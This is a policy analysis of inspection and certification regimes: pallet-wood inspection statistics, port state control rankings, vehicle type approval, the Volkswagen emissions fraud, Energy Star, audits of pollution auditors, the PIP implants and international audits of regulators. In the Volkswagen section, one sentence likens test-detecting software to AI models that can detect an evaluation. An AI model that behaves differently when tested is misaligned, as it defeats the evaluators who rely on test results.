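### What a clean record leaves open

A run of clean inspections limits how common violations are likely to be, but never proves that there are none. At 95 percent confidence, the upper limit on the violation rate after n clean inspections is roughly 3/n, so after 300 clean inspections, as many as 1 percent of consignments could still be in violation. If inspections detect only 80 percent of violations, the limit rises to about 1.25 percent.

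In the AQIM data, inspectors found no borers in roughly 20,000 Canadian consignments between 2003 and 2020, so the rate at which they would find them is very unlikely to exceed 0.015 percent. Canadian packaging was exempt from the standard, so this record is no evidence that anyone treated the wood.

Inspectors also found no borers in 59 Turkish consignments in 2003–2004, but about 1 percent of later Turkish consignments were infested. This difference could be due to chance, although Haack and colleagues read it as a deterioration. Finding no borers in 59 consignments is compatible with an infestation rate of up to 5 percent, and if the rate had been about 1 percent all along, the chance of 59 clean results in a row would have been better than even.

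Measuring a change in the infestation rate takes many more inspections than finding a single violation. At a rate of 0.22 percent, a year of AQIM produces about 13 infested consignments, but chance alone could easily make it 8 or 18. One year with 13 finds is compatible with a rate from about 0.12 to 0.37 percent. Eleven years of data narrow the range to between 0.18 and 0.26 percent.

In their 2014 study, Haack and colleagues calculated how likely their sample was to reveal a real improvement. If the standard had cut infestation by 70 percent, they would have had a 70 to 90 percent chance of a statistically significant result. If it had halved infestation, the chance would have been only 38 to 62 percent, depending on the threshold for significance and on whether they included Mexico. The study's mostly non-significant results are therefore only weak evidence that the standard did not halve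 infestation.

The comparison was limited by the small sample from before the rule took effect, only about 6,300 consignments, of which 12 were infested. By a standard approximation, an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the infestation rate from 0.2 to 0.1 percent would have required about 18,500 inspections before the change and as many after it, or roughly three years of AQIM on each side. Officials can add inspections after a rule takes effect, but by then they can't collect more baseline data.

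### When inspection deters

Inspection can also change what firms do before the inspector arrives. A firm that cares only about money will comply if:

chance of inspection × chance of detection × penalty > saving from non-compliance

Suppose a pallet maker saves $200 per consignment by stamping wood without treating it. Inspectors open one consignment in 100 and recognise a violation four times out of five. To make cheating unprofitable, the penalty must exceed $200 / (0.01 × 0.8), or $25,000. If inspectors opened one consignment in ten, the penalty would only need to exceed $2,500.

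These numbers are too optimistic for wood packaging, because inspectors usually notice a false stamp only if they find live insects. If 4.3 percent of untreated consignments contain borers, as in the old New Zealand survey, and inspectors spot 80 percent of those, the chance of detecting a false stamp is about 3.4 percent. The necessary penalty then rises to about $580,000. Improving detection, for instance through stricter audits of the treatment plants, would probably be cheaper.

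Losing the right to use the stamp is also a penalty, because the plant loses its future export business, which may be worth more than any fine an authority would impose. A fine on the importer deters the pallet maker only if the importer can pass the cost on to the maker or change suppliers.

The calculation fails when a firm cannot pay the fine. If the pallet maker's assets are worth $100,000, a fine of $580,000 deters it no more than one of $100,000, because either would bankrupt it and limited liability usually protects the owners' other property. To deter this firm, inspectors would have to open about 6 percent of consignments instead of 1 percent, and more if it were already close to bankruptcy.

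The condition compares the penalty with the firm's saving and leaves out the harm to others, which is a different problem when that harm could be catastrophic. One infested crate could start an outbreak that costs far more than the company is worth, and a fine would come only after the insects had escaped. Deterrence also does little to prevent mistakes a firm doesn't know it is making, such as relying on a faulty temperature probe.

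Haack and colleagues think that bringing infestation close to zero would take both highly effective treatments and nearly universal compliance. They doubt that exporters will comply that widely without either very strong incentives or both intensive oversight and significant penalties.

### How ship inspections steer later inspections

Shipping authorities use past findings to decide which ships to inspect next. Every merchant ship is registered in a country, known as its flag state, which must ensure that the ship meets international rules on safety, pollution and working conditions. Many flag states delegate surveys and certification to outside bodies called recognised organisations. Inspectors in foreign ports can also examine a visiting ship, regardless of its certificates, under a system called port state control.

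The Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU) coordinates these inspections among the maritime authorities of 27 active members, all of them European except Canada. They use a common database, so inspectors at each port can see a ship's record from the others. Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 16,474 inspections of about 14,500 ships in 2025. Inspectors found at least one deficiency in 60 percent of inspections and detained the ship in 4.18 percent (688 cases). Members also banned ships from their ports 19 times, usually after repeated detentions.

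The detention rate rose from about 3 percent in 2019 to 4.03 percent in 2024. The Paris MoU sees the increase as a possible sign of declining standards, though it did not identify any particular type of deficiency as the main cause. But the rate was nearly 3.9 percent in 2016 and 2017, so the rate just before the pandemic may have been unusually low.

Every year the Paris MoU ranks flag states by their detentions over the previous three years. It starts from an acceptable detention rate of 7 percent and allows for chance. A flag with N inspections goes on the Black List if its detentions exceed:

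0.07N + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93)

Ships flying Cameroon's flag had 138 inspections and 44 detentions in 2023–2025. A detention rate of 7 percent would have meant about 10 detentions, and the formula sets the Black List limit at 15. A similar formula with minus signs gives the White List limit, and flags between the two limits go on the Grey List. The latest lists contain 40 white, 19 grey and 10 black flags, and leave out flags with fewer than 30 inspections.

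| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Detention rate | Limit for Black List | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | 140 | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | 433 | White |
| Tunisia | 31 | 5 | 16.1% | 5 | Grey |
| Saint Kitts and Nevis | 372 | 42 | 11.3% | 35 | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | 15 | Black |

Tunisia ranks better than Saint Kitts and Nevis despite a higher detention rate, because its 31 inspections are too few to rule out bad luck. Panama is on the White List although its detention rate is well above the average, because flags are judged against a fixed rate of 7 percent, not against the average. Panama also had the most bans in these three years, with seven. Cameroon had six from a small fraction of the inspections, so the number of bans means little without the number of inspections.

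The Paris MoU ranks recognised organisations with the same formula but sets the acceptable rate at 2 percent. It counts only detentions for which the organisation bears some responsibility, such as when it certified a ship it should not have. DNV, one of the biggest, had 26 such detentions in 18,350 inspections, or 0.14 percent, while the Bulgarian Register of Shipping had 11 in 273, or 4 percent. A certificate's value therefore depends heavily on who issued it, much as with the country code on a pallet.

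From July 2026, the new rankings help determine each ship's risk profile, according to *Rising detention rates and recurring areas of concern in Paris MoU Annual Report 2025*, a summary by the marine surveyors' institute IIMS. A ship can count as low risk only if its flag state is on the White List and has shown that it underwent an international audit. A flag state or certifier that tolerates bad ships therefore exposes its other clients to more inspections, which gives those clients a reason to leave.

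### Does targeting work?

Past detentions help identify ships that are likely to fail inspection. In 2025, ships from the ten black-listed flags accounted for 5 percent of inspections and 20 percent of detentions. These figures overstate how well the list predicts detentions, because the Paris MoU compiled it partly from those same detentions. But poor results persist from year to year. Among flags with at least 20 inspections in 2025, Cameroon, Tanzania and Comoros had the highest detention rates, and all three had rates above 24 percent in 2024. Some of this persistence may come from inspectors searching harder when they see a notorious flag.

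It is harder to show that targeting makes shipping safer. In a statement carried by World Ports' *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*, the Tokyo MOU, a similar agreement for the Asia-Pacific region, claims that a falling casualty rate and its strong correlation with the detention rate have proved its success. The organisation is assessing its own work, and the correlation does not prove that inspections made shipping safer, because newer ships would cause fewer accidents and fewer detentions even if inspections had no effect. A convincing test would compare similar ships under different inspection regimes, or examine what happened when a regime changed its targeting rules.

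Targeting also distorts the detention rate. If a tenth of all ships are high-risk, and 20 percent of these deserve detention compared with 2 percent of the rest, the true rate for the whole fleet is 3.8 percent. But if inspectors devote half of their inspections to the high-risk ships, they will record a rate of 11 percent. The recorded rate will rise further if they get better at picking out such ships, even if the condition of the ships stays the same.

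For this reason, a rising rate in Europe and a falling one in Asia do not show that the two fleets are moving in opposite directions. Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025* records another fall in the detention rate in a year with 35,546 inspections, the most in the MOU's history. Even ships under one flag fare differently from region to region. Maritime Cyprus' *Cyprus Fleet Port State Control Performance 2023 - 2025* (2026) reports that the Cypriot fleet's detention ratio over those three years was lowest under the US Coast Guard. The regimes may differ in strictness or in how they choose ships, or different ships may visit each region.

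Unlike PestID, the Paris MoU publishes inspections that found no problems. Outsiders can download the results and compare ships of the same type and flag, or reweight the results to match the whole fleet. This corrects for targeting by any characteristic in the data, but not for an inspector's decision to check a ship because its hull looked rusty.

Inspecting some ships at random would deal with that problem too. If the true detention rate is about 4 percent, 1,000 random inspections would measure it to within about 1.2 percentage points. They would take up 6 percent of the current workload, and inspectors could still direct the rest at the ships they suspect most.

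Random selection would still miss ships that never enter a member's port. The Paris MoU warns that ships operating outside legitimate oversight, some of them probably substandard, pass through its members' coastal waters without stopping at their ports. It also reports a rise in false flags and fraudulent certificates. If the worst operators avoid these ports more often, the detention rate could fall even as the danger at sea grows.

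## Is approval by an outside body more reliable than self-certification?

Some ship certifiers are far more reliable than others, so it is unclear whether an outside certificate is generally more reliable than the supplier's own declaration. Cars are a good test case because governments set similar safety requirements for similar vehicles but check compliance differently.

### Two ways to certify a car

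American carmakers certify the safety of their own vehicles, a process described in Deka and Sarkar's *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (2026). The manufacturer decides that a model meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, labels the vehicles as compliant and starts selling them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) tests some vehicles afterwards and investigates defects. Since 2000, manufacturers have also had to report possible safety defects to NHTSA, including recalls they carry out abroad.

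Japan, the countries of the European Union and many others approve each type of vehicle before sale. The manufacturer submits sample vehicles and documents, and an authority or a designated testing service examines them. Under a UN treaty of 1958, a part or system approved in one member country counts as approved in every other member that applies the same regulation. This spares manufacturers a great deal of repeated testing, but if one authority approves a part by mistake, those other countries accept it too.

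A second treaty, from 1998, accommodates countries that don't approve vehicles in advance, such as the United States. Its members agree on common technical requirements, but each decides how to check compliance, and they don't recognise each other's approvals. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that members should start a national process to adopt each new regulation. A member that decides against adoption only has to give its reasons in writing.

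In practice, the regimes are less different than this suggests, and the United States uses both models.

| Regime | Before sale | After sale |
|---|---|---|
| US vehicle safety | The manufacturer certifies its own vehicles | NHTSA tests some vehicles and investigates defects |
| US vehicle emissions | The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must issue a certificate. It relies on the manufacturer's data and repeats some tests | The EPA can test cars in use |
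| EU type approval | An authority approves the vehicle type | The same authority checks samples and certificates from production |
| Japanese type designation | The transport ministry reviews sample vehicles, documents and quality control | The manufacturer inspects every car. Since April 2026 the ministry has also tested samples from production |

Comparing road deaths can't show which regime works better, because countries also differ in their roads, speed limits, driving habits and vehicle sizes. Known failures are better evidence of what each kind of check can miss.

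### How Volkswagen's diesels passed

The EPA had certified Volkswagen's American cars before sale, and European authorities had approved the European versions, so the company's emissions fraud was not simply a failure of self-certification.

In the official test, a car runs through a fixed sequence of speeds on rollers in a laboratory, and nobody steers. According to the EPA's notice of violation from September 2015, Volkswagen's software used the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure to detect when the car was being tested. The software ran the emissions controls fully during a test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

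Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in a 2014 study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation. They put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW generally stayed within it. California's air regulator then ran its own tests. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and offered a software update, but the cars still emitted too much.

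Volkswagen admitted the deception only after the EPA and California made clear they would not certify its 2016 diesels without an explanation. The regulators had missed the fraud when they approved earlier models, but their power to withhold the next approval helped end it. A regulator that could act only after sale would have had to build a case for penalties or a recall while customers were already buying the new cars.

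To expose Volkswagen's software, regulators needed a test that the car could not detect. More independence or more paperwork would not have exposed it. Deka and Sarkar point out that the certification documents were complete and consistent and that the test results were real measurements. An incorruptible examiner who followed the official procedure would have obtained the same results. Evaluators face the same difficulty with AI models that can detect an evaluation.

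The European Union has since added on-road emissions tests to its approval procedure. It has also given the European Commission the power to test vehicles itself and to fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car. Both changes make approval less dependent on a single prepared test.

### Who discovers false certification evidence?

Deka and Sarkar collected thirteen failures of compliance documents in the car industry that became public between 2012 and 2024, nine of them in Japan's certification scandals. Routine document checks exposed none of them. The companies reported seven themselves, one of them during a review that the Japanese government had ordered. Of the other six, regulators' inspections and tests exposed two, customers or outside researchers two, an internal investigation one, and accidents one.

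This is weaker evidence against outside checking than it seems. Deka and Sarkar define routine verification as the review of documents by customers, certifiers and the manufacturer's own final inspectors, a definition that excludes the two failures regulators found. They also selected known scandals, so their collection omits cases in which a certifier rejected a bad application and the manufacturer corrected it. The collection therefore cannot give a success rate for either model, but it shows how manufacturers got past the checks.

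The approval systems for Daihatsu and Nissan cars relied on evidence that the manufacturers produced themselves. At Daihatsu, a Toyota subsidiary, an independent panel found 174 irregularities affecting 64 models, with some dating back to 1989. They included false statements in test reports and modified test vehicles. The panel blamed tight schedules and pressure to pass at the first attempt. At Nissan, uncertified staff had routinely signed off final inspections, and the company had to recall about 1.2 million cars.

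General Motors' Indian subsidiary got around inspections of the product itself. Indian authorities tested emissions from production vehicles, but employees had set aside engines with unusually low emissions for those inspections. The readings were accurate but were a poor guide to emissions from the cars that customers bought.

Some of the Japanese breaches posed no danger. Toyota ran one fuel-leakage test with an 1,800 kg barrier instead of the prescribed 1,100 kg, which made the test harsher. Suzuki derived the driving resistance of 26 models from component measurements instead of the required coasting test, and retests indicated that it had not overstated fuel economy. A count of procedural breaches therefore overstates the number of unsafe or inefficient cars. An approval authority still has reason to insist on a common procedure, because it can't compare results without one.

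### The new UN rules for driverless cars

The UN's vehicle forum adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the forum held two votes on identical requirements. More than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 Agreement took part in one vote and approved the rules unanimously. In the other, 13 countries, including the United States, Canada and China, added the rules to the 1998 Agreement.

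The rules for type approval were not yet in force in early October. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) and ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) give a start date about a month after the vote. However, a United Nations notice dated 30 July (2026) gives the parties to the 1958 Agreement six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027.

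The rules contain few tests that a vehicle simply passes or fails. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, calls the safety case its centre of gravity. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk in the conditions for which the manufacturer designed it. The manufacturer has to:

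- run a safety management system over the vehicle's whole life, with periodic independent audits, both internal and external
- test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that the simulations are credible
- record safety-related driving data, monitor vehicles in use and report safety problems to the authorities

WAM adds that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human. A purely statistical test of this would be impractical before sale. American drivers cause roughly 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is no higher, because n trials without a failure limit the failure rate to about 3/n. After any major software change, the earlier miles might no longer count.

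Under the 1958 Agreement, an approval authority will examine the safety case and the management system before a vehicle is sold, and can demand demonstrations, audits and further tests. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Switzerland asked whether authorities in countries that receive an approved vehicle would have the same powers. Britain replied that the provision applied only to the authority granting the approval. The other countries therefore have to rely on that authority's judgement, even when it accepts a weak argument. Two competent authorities could also easily disagree about what counts as an unreasonable risk.

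For this reason, the parties are also writing guidance on what evidence to expect. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) shows that the guidance was still a draft in the spring, with a review due in September. The international motoring federation FIA cautioned in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that the rules are the beginning of a framework and do not definitively validate the technology.

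The 1998 version also requires a safety case, but a country with self-certification could let the manufacturer judge its own case and examine the evidence only after a problem. This fits poorly with American law, which requires federal vehicle standards to be objective and specific, so that both the manufacturer and NHTSA can tell whether a car complies. It is much harder to disprove a claim of "no unreasonable risk" than to show that a car missed a required braking distance. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States won't write the UN text into its regulations, although the text may still influence what American regulators regard as good evidence.

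For now, American states decide which driverless cars may use their roads. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (Ahsan, Al Hasan and colleagues, 2026) sorts the states' approaches into three groups. Georgia and North Carolina require little beyond registration, insurance and compliance with existing law. Arizona and Washington also require a self-certification, a plan for dealing with the police and reports after deployment. California, Pennsylvania, Texas and the District of Columbia require a permit. Texas introduced its permit requirement only in September 2025, as more driverless cars appeared and safety concerns grew.

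### Energy Star and the gas-powered alarm clock

Energy Star is a US government label for products that use little energy. By 2010, manufacturers had put it on more than 40,000 products (Waters, 2010, *Energy Star program is under fire*). Most of these manufacturers supplied their own efficiency data, which the government did not verify.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested this arrangement with fake applications. According to Government Executive's *Energy Star program comes under attack* (2010), the GAO set up four fake companies between June 2009 and March 2010, and all four easily became Energy Star partners. It then submitted 20 invented products. The Day's *GAO gets Energy Star approval for phony products* reports that 15 received the label, including an alarm clock powered by petrol, while two were rejected and three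 got no answer. Real companies found the fake firms on the list of partners and sent them purchase requests.

GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) also describes where the controls worked. The programme required outside verification for only four of the 20 products. In two of these cases, the requirement stopped the investigators because the programme insisted on a verifier it had chosen. In another, the investigators got past the requirement by declaring, without any check, that their product met a safety standard.

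GAO's test showed how easily a dishonest firm could get the label, but it examined no real products, so it could not show how many labelled products in shops wasted energy. According to Green Building Advisor's *The Energy Star Audit Wobble*, the EPA replied that tests of products on sale and policing by competitors kept standards up, and one official added that the fake products posed no problem for consumers because they didn't exist. The EPA's position had some support, since its inspector general had tested real products the year before and nearly all the labelled ones met the requirements. Self-certification seems to have worked tolerably for established manufacturers, who had a reputation to lose, but to have offered almost no protection against fraudsters.

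Since 2011, the EPA has required outside certification for every product. A laboratory that the EPA recognises must test the product, and a recognised certification body must review the results. The manufacturer still chooses and pays the certification body, and it can sometimes use its own laboratory under supervision. But the certification bodies must also retest a share of the certified models every year, choosing some at random and others because of complaints or earlier failures.

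In the results the EPA has published since, most retested models pass and a minority lose the label. We can't measure from these results how much the change improved compliance, because the EPA did not test products on this scale before 2011. The change did close the loophole that GAO had used, since a laboratory can't test a product that doesn't exist.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

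The best evidence on how to organise outside checks comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Large factories there had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their air and water pollution and report the results to the state regulator. The factory chose and paid the auditor, so an auditor who reported violations risked losing the client to a more lenient competitor.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan described an experiment with this system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They worked with the regulator and 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half of the factories, chosen at random, came under new rules for two years, while the rest continued to hire their own auditors. The new rules had several parts:

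- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- The auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
- A separate technical team revisited some factories soon after the audit and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings had been accurate.

Under the old system, auditors at the other factories reported that 7 percent exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, but repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. The auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the legal limits. Some auditors had probably never taken the measurements, since an honest audit could cost more than factories paid for one.

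Under the new rules, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met a limit. Many auditors worked during the same period for both factories under the new rules and factories that were not, and the same firm reported more truthfully where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The factories then reduced their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. The worst polluters accounted for most of the reduction. That makes sense because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as closing a factory, for extreme violations, and accurate reports made those penalties a more realistic threat.

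The experiment provides unusually strong evidence that changing who chooses, pays and checks auditors can change what they report. It also shows that an outside certificate can be nearly worthless when the company being examined controls the relationship with its auditor. The experiment tested all the changes together, so it cannot show whether random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements mattered most. It also did not compare outside audits with self-certification, since every factory had an auditor.

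*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports a related experiment in which the same four economists worked with the Gujarat regulator to test more frequent inspections by its own staff. Factories in the treatment group were more than twice as likely to be inspected and cited for breaking the limits. But the regulator did not impose costly penalties more often, and average emissions did not fall significantly. Extra inspections add little if they mostly uncover violations that the regulator will not punish.

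### The breast implants that a certifier had approved

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold silicone breast implants in Europe and elsewhere with the CE marking. TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier, had examined the design and assessed the company's quality system in a procedure close to module H. The approved design used medical-grade silicone, but PIP filled most of its implants with a much cheaper industrial gel that it mixed itself.

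TÜV Rheinland visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told the police that he had ordered staff to hide the truth from the certifier. The auditors didn't test implants from the production line or look at purchasing records, which might have shown that PIP was buying far too little approved silicone for the number of implants it sold. Auditors of pallet makers use the same comparison to detect stamps on untreated wood.

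French government inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then some 300,000 or more women had received the implants. The US Food and Drug Administration had inspected the factory ten years earlier, when PIP wanted to sell saline implants in America, and had warned the company about serious shortcomings in its manufacturing. That inspection shows that an outsider could find problems at the plant, although it concerned a different product and does not prove that American officials would have found the industrial gel.

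A German patient sued TÜV Rheinland, and the case reached the European Court of Justice. In 2017, the court ruled that the law of the time required certifiers to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records only if they had evidence that a device might not comply. But a certifier that sees only what the manufacturer prepares is unlikely to find such evidence. EU law now requires certifiers of most medical devices to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and to test samples.

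### What makes an outside check work

Certifiers paid by their clients have a reason to be lenient, but not all of them are. Shipowners pay DNV, which has a good record, just as they pay the registers with poor ones. The difference may partly reflect the ships they certify, but port authorities also publish each certifier's record and inspect its clients' ships more often if the record is bad. Before the experiment in Gujarat, nobody compared the auditors' readings with the true emissions, so an honest auditor could not gain a reputation for honesty. Letting companies pay their examiners is therefore most dangerous when the examiners' mistakes stay hidden.

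Repeating some of the auditors' work is a fairly cheap remedy. Suppose an auditor falsifies 15 reports a year, and a second team repeats one audit in ten at random. The second team has a 79 percent chance (1 − 0.9^15) of revisiting at least one of the 15, whereas any single factory has only a 10 percent chance of a repeat visit. Because there are far fewer auditors than factories, a small number of repeat audits can put every dishonest auditor at risk of being caught. The penalty has to be serious, such as the loss of the auditor's licence.

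The examiner also needs access to evidence that could reveal a breach. At PIP this would have meant invoices and implants from the production line. Volkswagen's examiners had the car, but would also have needed its software or measurements on the road. Kobe Steel, a Japanese metal producer, rewrote inspection data for aluminium and copper that it sold to about 500 customers, and its own staff validated the certificates. Deka and Sarkar note that a stricter type of certificate requires a countersignature from someone independent of the manufacturer. The countersignature helps only if that person witnesses the test instead of reading its results.

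Examiners have to keep control of whatever the company could otherwise manipulate, and that covers more than the timing of a visit. TÜV Rheinland let PIP know when it was coming, the Indian authorities let General Motors influence which engines they tested, and the emissions regulators let Volkswagen know exactly how they would test. An unannounced visit would not have exposed Volkswagen's software, and a secret test procedure would not have stopped GM's employees from preparing special engines.

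However, unpredictable tests make it harder for manufacturers to know what the law requires and harder to compare results. The European road test addresses this by limiting temperature, altitude and driving style while leaving the exact trip open. Manufacturers know the range of conditions in which a car must perform, but can't tune it to one fixed sequence of speeds.

### The reply from defenders of self-certification

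Defenders of self-certification can still object that good outside checks are expensive. Suppose 1 percent of products are dangerous and each dangerous one causes $1 million of harm. The expected harm is then $10,000 per product. If certification costs $5,000 per product and stops 80 percent of the dangerous ones, it prevents $8,000 of harm and is worth the money. If it stops only 12 percent, roughly the share of particulate violations that the old Gujarat audits reported, it prevents $1,200 of harm, less than a quarter of its cost. In that case, society would do better to accept the manufacturer's declaration and spend the money testing products already on sale.

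This calculation ignores deterrence, which would favour certification if firms improved their products beforehand because they expected to fail. It also ignores delay, though a safer car or a more efficient refrigerator does no good while it waits for approval. Ahsan and colleagues add that one-time approvals are poorly suited to driverless cars, because manufacturers keep changing the software. Requiring a new approval for every update would delay even urgent safety fixes, but without any new approvals the cars on the road would soon differ from the one that was approved.

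Approval authorities also need staff who understand the product. Ahsan and colleagues rate the workload as high for permit systems and light for basic legal compliance. An authority without enough experts may accept the manufacturer's analysis, in which case the public is paying for what is effectively self-certification.

The defenders' other main argument is that self-certification leaves no doubt about who is liable. An outside certificate can make liability less clear. In the PIP litigation, French courts disagreed for years about whether TÜV Rheinland had been negligent, until an appeal court in Paris held it liable in 2021, more than a decade after the fraud came to light.

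But PIP also shows the limits of relying on the manufacturer's liability. The company went into liquidation within weeks of the discovery, and Mas's prison sentence did not compensate the patients, who sued the certifier because it still had money. Volkswagen could pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion and civil settlements several times as large. Liability can support self-certification among companies of that size when someone can measure the harm and trace it to the product. Even in Volkswagen's case, it took outside researchers with their own equipment to discover the problem.

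## Who checks the national regulators?

An authority that accepts a foreign mark relies on a regulator it does not control. American inspectors learn more from the country code on a pallet than from the presence of the stamp. Under the 1958 vehicle agreement, countries accept approvals from authorities whose judgement they may doubt. An importing state can't send officials to every foreign treatment plant, shipyard and test track, but it can try to find out whether the foreign regulator has adequate laws and enough inspectors, and whether it acts on their findings.

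In aviation, shipping and finance, international bodies check national regulators on behalf of all their members. Their auditors visit ministries and supervisory agencies but do not certify any airline, ship or bank.

### Aviation: a public score for each state

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets technical standards for international flights and has audited its member states since 1999. Its audit teams include experts on short-term loan from national governments. The teams work through a standard list of questions, which ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* groups under eight elements of safety oversight. The elements include the country's basic aviation law, the national regulator's staff, its surveillance of airlines and its ability to resolve the problems it finds.

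If a state can't produce enough evidence on a question, ICAO issues a finding. The state's score is the percentage of applicable questions on which it satisfied the auditors. So the state has to show that its system works, but a missing training record may lower its score as much as a missing inspection programme.

ICAO publishes the scores by technical area, and its *Safety Audit Results* lets anyone compare a state with the world average. In the 2022–2024 audits, the average score was 68.67 percent. States scored lowest on resolving safety issues (57.14 percent), surveillance (63.07 percent) and qualified technical staff (63.21 percent). ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge* reports the same three weaknesses and a worldwide average of 69 percent for 2025.

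A low score carries no automatic penalty. ICAO's most serious finding is a "significant safety concern", meaning that a state has created an immediate risk by letting an operator fly without meeting the minimum requirements. Even then, the sanctions come from other governments. After ICAO raised such a concern about Thailand in 2015, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the United States barred them from starting new services. Thailand then re-examined its airlines, and ICAO lifted the concern in 2017.

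Many scores are old. According to ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026), the programme carried out only 20 activities in 2025, and seven others were postponed. At that pace, reaching all 193 members once would take almost ten years, or longer if some of the 20 were follow-up visits. ICAO also recorded 2,862 new findings and closed 985. The official who runs the programme wants to explore a time limit for old results.

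### Shipping: audits on agreed terms

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), also a UN agency, audits how states carry out their duties under its treaties on safety and pollution. The audits became mandatory in 2016, and IMO has since audited 168 of its member states, or 94 percent. Unlike ICAO, IMO does not rank states by an overall score.

IMO (2025) revised the rules for the second round of audits, which starts in July 2027. The Secretary-General chooses the auditors from government nominees, but the audited state has to agree to the team and sign a memorandum before the audit can begin. The auditors examine the state's laws, its enforcement and its control over the private organisations that survey ships on its behalf. The state gets at least 18 months' notice, and up to nine years may pass between audits.

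A state can have a shorter audit if three percentages average at least 70: the legal obligations it reports meeting, the satisfactory answers in its questionnaire, and the earlier findings it has corrected. A state with 95, 90 and 30 percent would average about 72 and qualify, although it had left most of the earlier findings uncorrected. The auditors still cannot skip a section with an open finding, but they can skip others largely because the state's own information is favorable.

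All member governments receive the audit report, but the public sees it only if the audited state agreed beforehand. The new rules add a public chart showing how well each state implements the audit standard. After a bad result, the state has to draw up a plan and correct the problems within three years, but IMO has no power to ban its ships. Port inspectors add some pressure. European ports classify a ship as low risk only if its flag state has undergone the audit, which gives states a reason to accept an audit but not necessarily to do well in it.

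### Finance: separate ratings for rules and results

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It has about 40 members, and nine regional bodies extend its network to more than 200 jurisdictions. Experts from other governments evaluate each country. In Canada's latest evaluation, assessors from six FATF members and a regional body spent three weeks in the country and interviewed about 700 people, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Canada's AML Report Card* (2026).

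The assessors give two sets of ratings, which Legal 500's *A Passing Grade With Homework* (2026) explains:

- Technical compliance covers the laws, institutions and powers that FATF's 40 Recommendations require. Each rating is compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant.
- Effectiveness covers 11 outcomes, such as whether authorities actually convict money launderers. Each rating is high, substantial, moderate or low.

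These ratings give an unusually direct measure of the gap between adopting rules and enforcing them. FATF (2022) reviewed evaluations of 120 jurisdictions and found that 76 percent of countries had satisfactorily implemented the Recommendations in their laws and regulations, up from 36 percent in 2012, but only 10 percent supervised banks and other businesses effectively. On beneficial ownership (who really owns a company), 52 percent had adequate laws and 9 percent were substantially effective.

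The true gap was probably somewhat smaller. FATF updated the technical ratings when countries changed their laws, but took the effectiveness ratings from the original evaluations, some many years old. A country could therefore get credit in these figures for passing a new law but not for enforcing it. This is unlikely to explain all of the difference between 52 and 9 percent, and assessors found many countries that had the laws but were not getting results from them.

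Canada and the United States show that a country can be better at enforcing rules than at writing them, or the reverse. The American figures come from ABC Color's *El GAFI alerta de deficiencias contra el blanqueo en Estados Unidos* (2026).

| Country, 2026 evaluation | Recommendations fully or largely met | Outcomes rated high or substantial | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 36 of 40 | 6 of 11 | Regular |
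| United States | 30 of 40 | 9 of 11 | Enhanced |

American authorities obtained 6,441 money laundering convictions between 2021 and 2025. But the United States exempts companies formed there from reporting their owners, and *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026) reports that FATF rated the country's ownership transparency low.

FATF publishes the full reports and gives each country a list of priority reforms to complete within three years. It also keeps a "grey list" of countries that have serious deficiencies but have committed to an action plan. In June 2026, FATF (2026) added Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq to this list and removed Algeria and Namibia. Its "black list" consists of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, and to apply stricter checks to business with Myanmar.

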